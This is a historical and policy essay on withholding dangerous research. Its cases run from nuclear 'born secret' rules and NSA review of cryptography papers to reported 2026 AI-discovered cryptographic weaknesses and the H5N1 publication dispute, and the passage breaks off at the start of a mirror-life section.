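In most fields, information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it. But in the United States, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists until the government releases it. This doctrine is called "born secret", and it applies no matter who thought of the information. If a physicist designed a bomb at home using library books, the design would be legally secret even if the physicist had never seen a classified document.

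In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had put it together from unclassified sources. The government sued, and in March a federal judge ordered the magazine not to publish it. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) is a book about the case.

That September, while the magazine was appealing, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a computer programmer's letter that contained much of the same information. Silencing the magazine could no longer keep the material secret, so the government dropped the suit. The appeals court never decided whether the born-secret doctrine violated the right to free speech, and no later court has settled the question.

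Morland didn't need a leak to write the article. Each of his facts may have been harmless alone, so a reviewer who cleared them one at a time could have been right every time. Any danger came from combining them. A reviewer can ask what a new paper adds to everything already in print, but nobody can check every combination, and the next paper may supply the missing fact.

The article probably did not give much help to another country's weapons programme. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs by 1968, so at least five governments already knew how to make one. A general explanation also leaves out most of the work of building a bomb. As Wellerstein puts it, "facts, by themselves, do not build bombs". The government's best argument was that a smaller country might save some time by learning which approach worked.

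People had tried to make the same point before. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how nine young physicists wrote a manuscript on the futility of scientific secrecy soon after the Second World War, and how it became a test of what scientists could say in public. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, used public information to design an atomic bomb on paper. Nobody built it, so it is hard to know how close he came to a working design, but the government took the paper seriously enough to classify it.

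The born-secret doctrine has the advantage of covering a dangerous idea before any official has read it. But scientists in the early years could not tell what the doctrine covered, and feared that publishing ordinary research might break the law. The government later adopted a milder rule for some new ways of enriching uranium, which lets researchers work openly until a method shows a "reasonable potential" for producing useful quantities. This allows much more open research, but someone has to notice when a method has reached that point, and the most important paper may already be out by then.

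### How the number of readers affects the risk

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how quickly the risk of a leak grows. Suppose *n* people can read a secret, and each has the same chance *p* of leaking it in any year, regardless of what the others do. The secret lasts *t* years only if every reader keeps it every year, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*).

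If *p* is 1%, the results are:

| Readers | Chance of a leak in 1 year | In 5 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 45% |
| 5 | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 20 | 18% | 63% | 98% |

Cutting the number of readers from 20 to three lowers the risk of a leak as much as making each of the 20 nearly seven times less likely to leak. Showing a secret to fewer people is usually easier than finding people who are seven times as trustworthy. However, fewer readers may judge the idea less well.

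The model treats all leaks as independent, which is unrealistic. Fuchs was a risk every year, while most of his colleagues probably never were. Suppose that 1% of readers are spies who leak a secret at once and the rest never leak. The average reader is then as risky in the first year as in the model, but the chance that a group of 20 includes a spy is only 18%, and it does not rise over time. Selecting readers carefully then matters a great deal, and a time limit on secrecy hardly reduces the risk of a leak.

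A thief can also steal secrets from the filing system that readers share, however loyal the readers are. If there is a 2% chance of this each year, the five-year risk of a leak with three readers rises from 14% to 22%. Such a theft can expose many secrets at once if they are all kept in a central file. Access matters in the same way. If 20 reviewers can all read the same 100 secrets, one spy among them can take all 100. Splitting the reviewers into five separate groups with 20 secrets each limits a single spy to 20, although the chance that there is a spy among the reviewers stays the same.

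It is also easy to leave people out of *n*, the number who know a secret. When George Davida and Adi Shamir received secrecy orders, for example, outsiders already knew about Shamir's work and may have had copies of Davida's, so even perfectly discreet reviewers might not have kept either secret. Limiting the number of readers at GCHQ would not have delayed Diffie and Hellman, who worked independently.

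### Secrets that held

Famous leaks give a distorted picture of how often secrets get out, because a secret that nobody leaked or rediscovered may still be secret. This is an unusual form of survivorship bias in which the successes are hidden.

Some of the atomic patents are rare public examples of secrecy that worked. In *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, Wellerstein estimates that the government has released and patented at least 500 of the wartime inventions. One is a method, probably related to uranium enrichment, for testing how badly a corrosive gas has damaged nickel. The Manhattan Project applied for the patent in September 1945, and the secrecy order lasted until September 2003. There is no public evidence that the method leaked in those 58 years.

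If five people at a time had been able to read that application, each with a 1% chance of leaking it per year, it would have had only about a 5% chance of staying secret that long. This is weak evidence that 1% is too pessimistic, because Wellerstein singled the patent out as the longest-kept of those he had found, and among hundreds of secret patents, a few would probably last that long by luck. A dull test for damaged nickel may also have attracted less interest than a bomb design.

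Some secrets that seem to have been kept may have leaked unnoticed. Gross's counts of words in print, for instance, could not have detected a spy. The best evidence on spying comes from the other side's files. Historians could compare what Fuchs passed on with what Soviet scientists made of it only because Russia published the documents about 60 years later.

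## What happened when the NSA asked to see cryptography research first?

The National Security Agency has twice tried to see American cryptography research before the public does. In 1981 it got a voluntary arrangement under which researchers could ask for its opinion of a paper and were free to ignore its advice. In 2026, after AI systems found weaknesses in cryptography already in use, the agency reportedly asked the leading AI companies to pause this research.

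The NSA is an awkward choice of reviewer because its two main jobs conflict. It reads foreign messages, which is easier when good cryptography is rare. It also protects the US government's messages, and finding weaknesses early helps it do that. An author who sends the agency a paper cannot tell which job its response will be based on.

### The Meyer letter

In July 1977, an engineer, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that had published early papers on public-key cryptography. He complained that its groups were "publishing and exporting technical articles on encryption and cryptology". US arms export rules covered cryptographic equipment, and sending technical information about it abroad could require a licence. On Meyer's reading, an American who described a new cipher in a journal with foreign subscribers might be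 breaking the law.

Meyer did not mention in the letter that he worked for the NSA. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, an IEEE official passed the letter on to members without comment, and reporters who obtained copies wrote that Meyer was an NSA employee. Admiral Bobby Inman, the agency's new director, denied that the NSA was behind it. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) also describes the warning as unofficial, though a researcher who received it in 1977 had no way of knowing that.

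The IEEE went ahead with a symposium that October where Martin Hellman's Stanford group was due to speak. On the advice of a university lawyer, Hellman presented his students' papers himself so that he would bear the legal risk. The government prosecuted nobody. In 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that it would be unconstitutional to use the export rules to make private scientists get permission before publishing cryptographic ideas.

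The NSA accepted that Hellman and Whitfield Diffie had worked without access to classified material. Even so, according to an internal history, the agency had regarded their method as classified, and "now it was out in the open". Diffie and Hellman had independently rediscovered what GCHQ already knew, so there was no leak to punish. The NSA could keep such work secret only by controlling researchers who had never agreed to secrecy.

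In early 1979 Inman publicly asked for that control, warning that unrestrained discussion of cryptology could damage the government's ability to gather intelligence and protect its secrets. The agency wanted the kind of legal power over cryptography that the government already had over nuclear weapon designs. The Encryption Compendium, which summarizes writing on encryption policy, reports that the NSA sought a law to limit publication but failed to persuade Congress or the Carter administration.

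The agency also intervened in research funding. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) describes two letters that Inman sent to the National Science Foundation in the summer of 1980 about grant proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA cipher. The NSA had concluded that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that both researchers contact the agency about funding instead.

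This put more pressure on researchers than Meyer's letter had, because it is much harder for a professor to disregard the organisation that pays for the work than to disregard a reviewer's advice. The foundation also had to follow an executive order on handling information that might need to be classified, so it could not simply exclude the NSA.

### The voluntary review of 1981

In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group at the NSA's request. Most of its members came from mathematical, computing and engineering societies. They included George Davida, whose cipher device had received a secrecy order two years earlier, and the NSA's own general counsel. The agency hoped that the group would recommend legal restraints. In February 1981 it recommended a voluntary system of prepublication review instead, which was to work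 as follows:

1. The NSA would tell authors and publishers, as precisely as it could, what kinds of cryptography papers it wanted to see.
2. An author or publisher who was willing would send the agency a manuscript.
3. The agency would read it promptly. It could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed.
4. An author who disagreed could take the case to a committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three from a list supplied by the head of the National Academy of Sciences.
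5. The committee would give its advice, and the author would remain free to publish.

The appeal was better designed than the one for secrecy orders, in which the objecting agency first judges the complaint against itself. Most of the committee would come from outside the NSA. Its members would hold security clearances, so the agency could show them evidence it could not show the author. The committee could not compel either side, but an author who heard the same warning from three independent scientists would have good reason to take it seriously.

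Davida dissented, arguing that the NSA's attempts at control were unnecessary and would discourage research, and that private companies and citizens needed good cryptography to protect their data. He thought the agency should do its job by staying ahead of other people rather than holding them back. His own experience gave him a grievance as well as reason to doubt the agency's judgment. But his point about companies and citizens has held up, since almost everyone who shops or banks online now depends on research from that period.

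The system's main strength was that authors could publish despite an NSA objection, so a reviewer who mistakenly objected to a harmless paper could do little damage. For the same reason, the system could not stop an author who was determined to publish something dangerous. Like any voluntary scheme, it also missed authors who did not think to submit their work.

Some American researchers submitted papers, and the NSA seems to have objected to very few. The number submitted would be a poor measure of success because it leaves out papers that researchers chose not to send and those they toned down or abandoned because they expected an objection. The law review article *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* concluded that the voluntary system had failed and called for legislation.

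A 1989 episode shows why the practice faded. Xerox sent the NSA a paper on fast encryption software by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented in 1977. The agency asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, agreed. But other reviewers already had copies, and one passed the paper to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

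The review was less voluntary for a government contractor than for a professor. Even when an author cooperated, the secret could still get out. By then cryptographers in many countries were publishing freely, so American authors who waited for the NSA's opinion risked losing credit to foreigners who didn't wait.

The government had also given up on restricting research and found a more effective control, which was to limit strong encryption in products through export licences. A company that wanted to sell the same software in the United States and abroad had a reason to weaken the encryption for both markets. Publishing a method did not give people a convenient program that used it, so the NSA could slow the spread of good cryptography for years after it had lost the argument about papers.

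In 1982, a National Academies panel advised against a broader return to secrecy. According to *Cryptography's Role*, the panel concluded that "security through secrecy" would chill science and eventually weaken the technology that American security depended on.

### AI attacks on HAWK and AES

In the 1970s, the NSA mostly worried that researchers would publish stronger codes, but in 2026 it had to deal with AI systems that could find weaknesses in existing codes.

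On 28 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found with little human help. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains how the model found them. One attack was on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum digital signature scheme, meant to stay secure even against a quantum computer powerful enough to break today's public-key methods. HAWK was a candidate in a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and had survived two years of expert review.

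HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid would help an attacker, but nobody had found a usable one in HAWK. The model found one in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For a small version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions meant for real use remained impractical to break, but would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended.

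The other attack was on AES, the most widely used cipher for scrambling data with a shared key. The standard version scrambles a message in ten rounds, and cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to see how large the safety margin is. The model sped up the best attack of its type on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attacker would still have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which is impossible in practice.

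Neither result put anyone's data at risk, because nobody had adopted HAWK and the AES attack did not work on the full cipher. Anthropic still warned HAWK's designers in June, before publishing, and gave advance copies to US officials and industry partners. It posted the attack to NIST's public mailing list on the day it published the papers.

Checking the results took more human effort than finding them. The model needed about a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was right. The HAWK attack was easier to check because anyone could run it on the small version and see whether it recovered the key. A government office that asked to see every significant finding first would also have to work out which findings were real before it could judge how dangerous they were.

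Anthropic ended by asking what researchers should do if a model found an attack that worked on systems people were using, which soon happened. It proposed that universities, governments and industry discuss the question.

### The December findings

On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had reported discoveries to them affecting cryptography now in use. The officials said the discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies backed the call, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

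Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the mathematics rather than in a particular program, so users would have to switch algorithms. The companies said that NIST's new post-quantum standards were unaffected and that the public faced no immediate threat.

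Both companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods, and the exact dates of the discoveries. They promised to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of over several years.

Outsiders therefore cannot check the findings, but a second government has vouched for them. Constantin reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid.

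The word "separately" matters because if two companies independently found the same weakness within a few months, a third group could probably find it too. It is unclear from the joint statement whether they found the same one, but even two different weaknesses found so close together suggest that there are more to find.

The announcements themselves carried some risk, because foreign codebreakers have more reason to look for a weakness once they know it exists. But persuading thousands of organisations to replace working cryptography without telling them why would have been very hard. The announcements named no algorithm and gave no method, which was a reasonable compromise, though it left users guessing which systems to fix first.

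### What the NSA reportedly asked for

Much less is certain about the NSA's part in this, because most of the details come from anonymous sources. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December, without naming sources, that the companies and the Trump administration had been talking privately since the summer. The article said that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

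This fits the joint statement. An attack can remain impractical even when a weakness greatly reduces the computation required, as with the larger versions of HAWK.

According to VandeHei, the administration asked the companies to pause the work, but it was unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials worried, among other things, that China might steal the work. That concern is sensible because a spy could copy a half-finished attack and finish it elsewhere.

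Reuters gave more detail the same day, citing two unnamed people. Its story, which Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work had nearly stopped in November. One of the two people said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

The same two people said that the NSA was considering three rules:

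- People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance to do sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI-powered codebreaking.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

Reuters could not establish whether the NSA meant these as formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. Anthropic and OpenAI have openly adopted something like the third rule. They said in their joint statement that they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

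The NSA responded on 8 December with a statement, quoted in The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). It said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", but working with the companies to protect them from foreign spies. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes another part of the statement, in which the agency said it was also "advancing research that improves national security".

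This denial is narrower than it sounds, because an agency could ask companies to stop one line of research and still believe that it was not slowing technology in general. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research.

None of the three companies confirmed the pause to Reuters. The best on-the-record evidence comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said on a podcast that "who sees what when" was the kind of decision the government "correctly has decided they get to make". He is unlikely to have said this if the government had made no such decision.

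### Buying time to replace weak cryptography

The case for holding back the methods is strong. An organisation that learns its cryptography is weak may need years to replace it, because the same algorithm can be in thousands of programs, devices and contracts. If the details came out before the replacement was finished, attackers could start at once, perhaps while defenders were still listing what to replace.

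Withholding the methods also protects old messages, which replacing the cryptography cannot do. The NSA has warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now, hoping to read it later. A bank that switches to a new algorithm in 2027 protects its later messages, but those a spy recorded in 2025 stay private only as long as nobody can break the old algorithm.

How much time secrecy gains depends mainly on how soon someone else finds the same weakness. Suppose five other groups could find it, each with a 10% chance of doing so in any six months. The secret then has about a 59% chance of lasting six months, but only about a 12% chance of lasting two years. The true numbers are unknown, but any similar figures favour a short period of secrecy and a very fast replacement programme.

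Altman defends the government by appealing to its special responsibility rather than to timing. He called codebreaking research a "huge national security issue" and encryption "a little bit of special case". His argument has some merit, because an AI company does not know which foreign codes the NSA depends on reading or how well American military networks would cope with an attack. The company also has commercial reasons to publish impressive results, and the NSA has more expertise in codebreaking than any other part of the government.

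But this argument supports telling the government about a dangerous finding much more than it supports stopping the search for others. One advantage of pausing is that spies can't steal an attack that nobody has developed. The value of a pause therefore depends on how well the companies can protect their work, and the NSA says that foreign intelligence services are targeting them.

### The objections

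Critics mostly doubt that the United States can keep this kind of knowledge to itself. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". A joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

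Soghoian also complained that the change to new encryption was rushed and that the government should give people much clearer information, according to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat* (2026). He accepted that the old encryption needed replacing anyway.

One of Reuters' anonymous sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Comparing the two figures overstates the loss, because the 90 days refer to the models' general abilities, which the companies can go on improving during a pause. The delay in cryptography itself could still matter a great deal if Chinese researchers are working on the same problems.

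Castro (2026) makes a different argument in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. Castro says that American consumers, businesses and the government will be more exposed to existing weaknesses if researchers cannot look for them.

An AI system found the flaw in HAWK, for example, while it was still a candidate for NIST approval, so nobody had to replace anything. If a pause had stopped that research in the spring, NIST might have approved HAWK, and people would have begun to rely on it. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding such flaws, because the world is only now moving to the new algorithms.

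The NSA is therefore urging people to move to new cryptography while reportedly holding up some of the research that would test it. The companies said their findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, but those standards have had much less scrutiny than the older methods they replace. Anthropic has published other papers that raise questions about the safety margins of some lattice-based cryptography, so the new methods need more testing. A narrower rule would let researchers publish attacks on algorithms that nobody has adopted and require private review only for attacks on widely used ones.

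Castro also gives two reasons not to trust the NSA's motives or the government's technical judgment. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which the government would hold spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually abandoned it. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA had secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating cryptographic keys to weaken it. NIST later withdrew the algorithm.

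Giving the NSA a first look would add to this conflict of interest, because an attack that threatens American banks may also let the agency read foreign messages. It could then be tempted to delay the warning. There is no evidence that it did so in 2026, and VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its public warning sooner than even the companies had expected.

The proposed clearances would be hardest on foreign researchers. The US government normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens, but American AI companies employ experts from around the world. According to one of Reuters' anonymous sources, some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and no longer be allowed to read it. The rule would stop them from improving or correcting the work, though they would still know the secret. It would also give them a good reason to take their next idea to an employer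 in another country.

Democracy Now! reports that the NSA's directive would also cut academics off from AI tools for encryption research. Anthropic had worked with academics in Zurich, Tel Aviv and Berlin to develop a public set of test problems for AI codebreaking. A clearance rule would make that sort of collaboration very difficult. Limits on customers could also stop a small company from checking its own products, unless the AI companies found a reliable way to tell it apart from an attacker.

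### How 1981 compares with 2026

The 1981 system was weak but had clear rules. The 2026 arrangement seems much stronger, but almost nobody outside the government and the companies knows its rules.

| | Voluntary review, 1981 | Reported pauses and proposals, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None needed, since authors took part by choice | Unclear |
| People affected | Authors and publishers of cryptography papers | Three AI companies and their staff, and possibly their customers |
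| Work affected | Manuscripts ready for publication | Research in progress, findings and the use of AI models |
| Time limit | A promise of prompt review | None reported |
| Appeal | An advisory committee of five, mostly from outside the NSA | None reported |
| If the NSA objects | The author may still publish | Unclear |

The largest difference is when the NSA steps in. A reviewer who reads a finished paper can judge its result, and the researcher has already learned something by doing the work. A pause comes before anyone knows what the research would have found, so it restricts every future result as if it were dangerous, including those that would have shown an algorithm to be safe.

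Stopping the research is also much easier now. In 1981 the NSA had to deal with scattered professors who needed little more than pencils and a university computer. In 2026 a few companies control the most capable models, so the agency can stop a large share of the work by persuading three of them. This advantage probably won't last long if other companies' models soon catch up.

Those companies may also find it hard to refuse. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". A company that expects to need the same officials' goodwill for its next product is in much the same position as Xerox in 1989, even if nobody threatens it. Altman's support for the government may be sincere, but he would have had good reason to express it even if it weren't.

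A secrecy order would not solve the government's legal problem, because it applies only to inventions for which someone has sought a patent, and the companies kept their attacks as research findings. Export controls might cover some of the work, but the Justice Department's 1978 advice suggests that the government would have trouble using them to stop Americans from publishing mathematical ideas. Voluntary cooperation avoids that legal dispute, and it also makes it unlikely that a judge will examine what the NSA asked for.

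This leaves the companies' researchers with fewer formal protections than an inventor under a secrecy order, who has rights to a yearly renewal decision, an appeal and compensation. Those rights have often helped inventors little in practice, but they do require an official to record a decision and review it later. The 2026 pause could have a natural end date, such as the middle of 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have replaced their own cryptography. Neither the NSA nor the companies have announced an end date.

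## How well have scientific panels judged dangerous papers?

Scientists have also vetted dangerous papers themselves instead of leaving the decision to an agency such as the NSA. They generally understood the work better than patent screeners did, but they missed some dangers and sometimes disagreed about what the same paper showed. They did best when they could give the sensitive details to a few people without publishing them.

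### The uranium pact that failed

In early 1939, soon after physicists learned that uranium atoms could split, Leo Szilard and a few friends tried to stop publication of research on chain reactions. Under their plan, described in Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately.

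The plan came close to working. Leading British physicists promised their support, a group in Washington agreed to hold back its papers, and the organisers recruited the editor of the *Physical Review*, which handled nearly all important American physics papers. But Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. As far as the group knew, only two refugees were behind the plan, and it doubted that everyone would keep to it. It also feared losing credit and research money to anyone who published first. A news story about harmless American work had made the French think the secret was already getting out.

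In April 1939 Joliot's group published an estimate that each splitting atom released three or four neutrons. The true number is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. This was an example of the unilateralist's curse, since one group's refusal to withhold its results was enough to defeat everyone else's restraint.

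### Gregory Breit's committee

For the next year, American physicists decided for themselves what to withhold. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that could itself split. Turner did not realise that he had described the easiest route to an atomic bomb.

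Other authors did not know they had anything to withhold. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, reporting the first step of the process Turner had predicted. Physicists from as far away as Britain protested. McMillan and Abelson had not connected their work with fission, so self-restraint could not have prevented this mistake, but a reviewer who had read Turner's paper probably would have.

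Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already proposed a committee to do this. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, dates the proposal to an April 1940 meeting at the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. Breit then wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, and they agreed to the following procedure:

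1. An editor who received a paper related to fission sent it to Breit's committee before printing it.
2. The committee passed the paper around by mail for comment.
3. If the committee thought the paper harmless, the journal could publish it. Otherwise the journal held it back, and only a limited number of researchers received copies.
4. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note acknowledging the authors' public spirit.

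Within a few weeks the committee controlled the publication of American fission research, with no government involvement. It helped a great deal that the German army was then overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, the leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

The recorded dates answered one of the French group's objections, because an author who withheld a paper could later prove who had been first. They were less help to young physicists who needed publications to get jobs. Szilard had suggested supplementing their salaries, but the government committee he approached did almost nothing.

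The *Physical Review* published withheld papers on plutonium in 1946. As with secrecy orders, ending the secrecy took more people's agreement than starting it. The journal's editor, John Tate, already had the authors' agreement but still asked for advice. In a reply quoted by APS News (2024), the physicist Edward Condon agreed that further delay would only harm research, but he wanted to check "every possible way" because of the "spy scare hysteria" of the time. He referred Tate to a former head of the Manhattan Project's declassification committee.

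The best evidence that withholding papers worked predates the committee. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but agreed when a senior colleague also asked. German scientists later got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of.

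Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is hard to establish, because a correct measurement would have removed only one obstacle to a German bomb. But the carbon result is a rare case where publishing a withheld paper would clearly have corrected an enemy's mistake.

### Georgy Flyorov notices the missing papers

The committee kept the contents of papers secret, but anyone who read the journals could see that the papers had stopped appearing. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, noticed. He and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. By 1942 Flyorov was a lieutenant in the Red Army.

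That year Flyorov noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on an atomic bomb, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one too. According to Scientific Russia's profile *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the army recalled him from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

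The lack of any American response to Flyorov's own discovery was another clue. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes Igor Golovin, an associate of the Soviet bomb project's scientific leader, who recalled that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

The change was visible even to non-specialists. Time magazine reported that the National Academy of Sciences had announced "voluntary censorship" of American scientific journals, and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice.

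Flyorov's letter probably mattered less than the spies did, since Soviet leaders could hardly have launched a bomb project based on missing articles. Still, he had guessed correctly, and the committee had no good way to prevent that. Letting more harmless uranium papers through would have made the gap less obvious, but the members would have had to judge each paper more finely and would have made more mistakes.

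### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that is often fatal in the few people who catch it. In the autumn of 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam was preparing to publish a paper on it in *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin was preparing to publish one in *Nature*. Both groups had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

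Until then, scientists had not known whether H5N1 could gain this ability. The papers therefore contained an important warning about a future pandemic, but also details that might help someone make such a virus on purpose.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies. Its advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), recommended in December 2011 that the journals publish the main findings but leave out details that could enable misuse. CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that this advice was not binding, but NIH agreed with it and both journals held the papers back. Selected scientists were to receive the full details, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*.

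About three months later the board changed its mind. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the authors had clarified key points and experts had discussed unpublished data. The authors then revised their papers, and the board met behind closed doors on 29 and 30 March to read the new versions and question them. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

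The 12 members in the majority and the 6 in the minority disagreed about a matter of fact. The majority thought the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly deadly and able to spread through the air between mammals. The minority thought Fouchier's appeared to be both, and that his paper would directly help someone misuse the work. Both sides had the same manuscript and had just heard from its author.

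They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the findings to help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses and plan vaccines. The minority replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, so looking for the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones. They added that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

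With a split like this, the result depends heavily on who sits on the panel. If the government had picked three of the 18 voters at random, there is about a 25% chance that most of them would have opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. With five voters, the chance is 18%. If any single member could have blocked a paper, Fouchier's would have stayed unpublished.

NIH endorsed the board's advice on 20 April. But the Dutch government was still using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting the revised paper to *Science*, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). Both papers came out later that year.

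Nobody is publicly known to have misused either paper. This is weak evidence that the majority was right, because dangers it missed can stay hidden.

### Why did the board change its mind?

The board's explanation is that it had better information. NIH lists the clarified manuscripts, advice from flu experts, unpublished data on how the disease was spreading, and security information. This explains the unanimous vote on Kawaoka's paper well, since even the minority thought that using less dangerous strains made it less of a threat. It explains the vote on Fouchier's less well, because a third of the board had the same information and still wanted to withhold the paper.

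Another explanation is that redaction had proved impractical. The original advice made sense only if the health officials and flu researchers who needed the missing details could get them. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, check them, send them the material and stop them from passing it on. The government had not built a system for this, and NSABB noted that many of the difficulties were legal. Without one, redaction would also have kept the details from the people watching for a pandemic.

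The board did not say outright that this was why it reversed itself. But it called for a system of controlled access in both its findings and its recommendations, and warned that papers unsuitable for wide release would probably appear "in the very near future". The minority agreed that such a system was needed.

The majority also worried that other countries would see the United States as hiding information that could protect their people, and would then cooperate less on flu. This was reasonable, because the virus was circulating mostly outside the United States. But a panel of scientists may not be the best judge of diplomatic harm, which has nothing to do with how dangerous a paper is.

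A more sceptical explanation is that the government wanted the dispute to end. NIH had paid for the research, and its parent department called the March meeting. The government had just issued a new policy for overseeing such research from an early stage, which made it easier to allow these two papers to be published. There is no proof that this changed anyone's vote, but outsiders cannot rule it out, because the meeting was closed and some of the evidence was classified.

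The lack of a sharing system seems to be the most important reason, because without one the board had to either publish the details to everyone or keep them from nearly everyone. New information may have persuaded some members that Fouchier's paper was less dangerous, but the board still said both papers raised concerns about misuse.

The board also recognised that it had been consulted too late. By the time a manuscript is ready, the researchers have done the dangerous work and several people know the result. The board wanted institutions to identify such research early, when they would have more options than cutting parts of a finished paper.

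### The mirror-life consultation

The bird flu panel had a finished experiment to judge, but the scientists who warned about "mirror life" in 2024 had to judge a prediction about something nobody had made.

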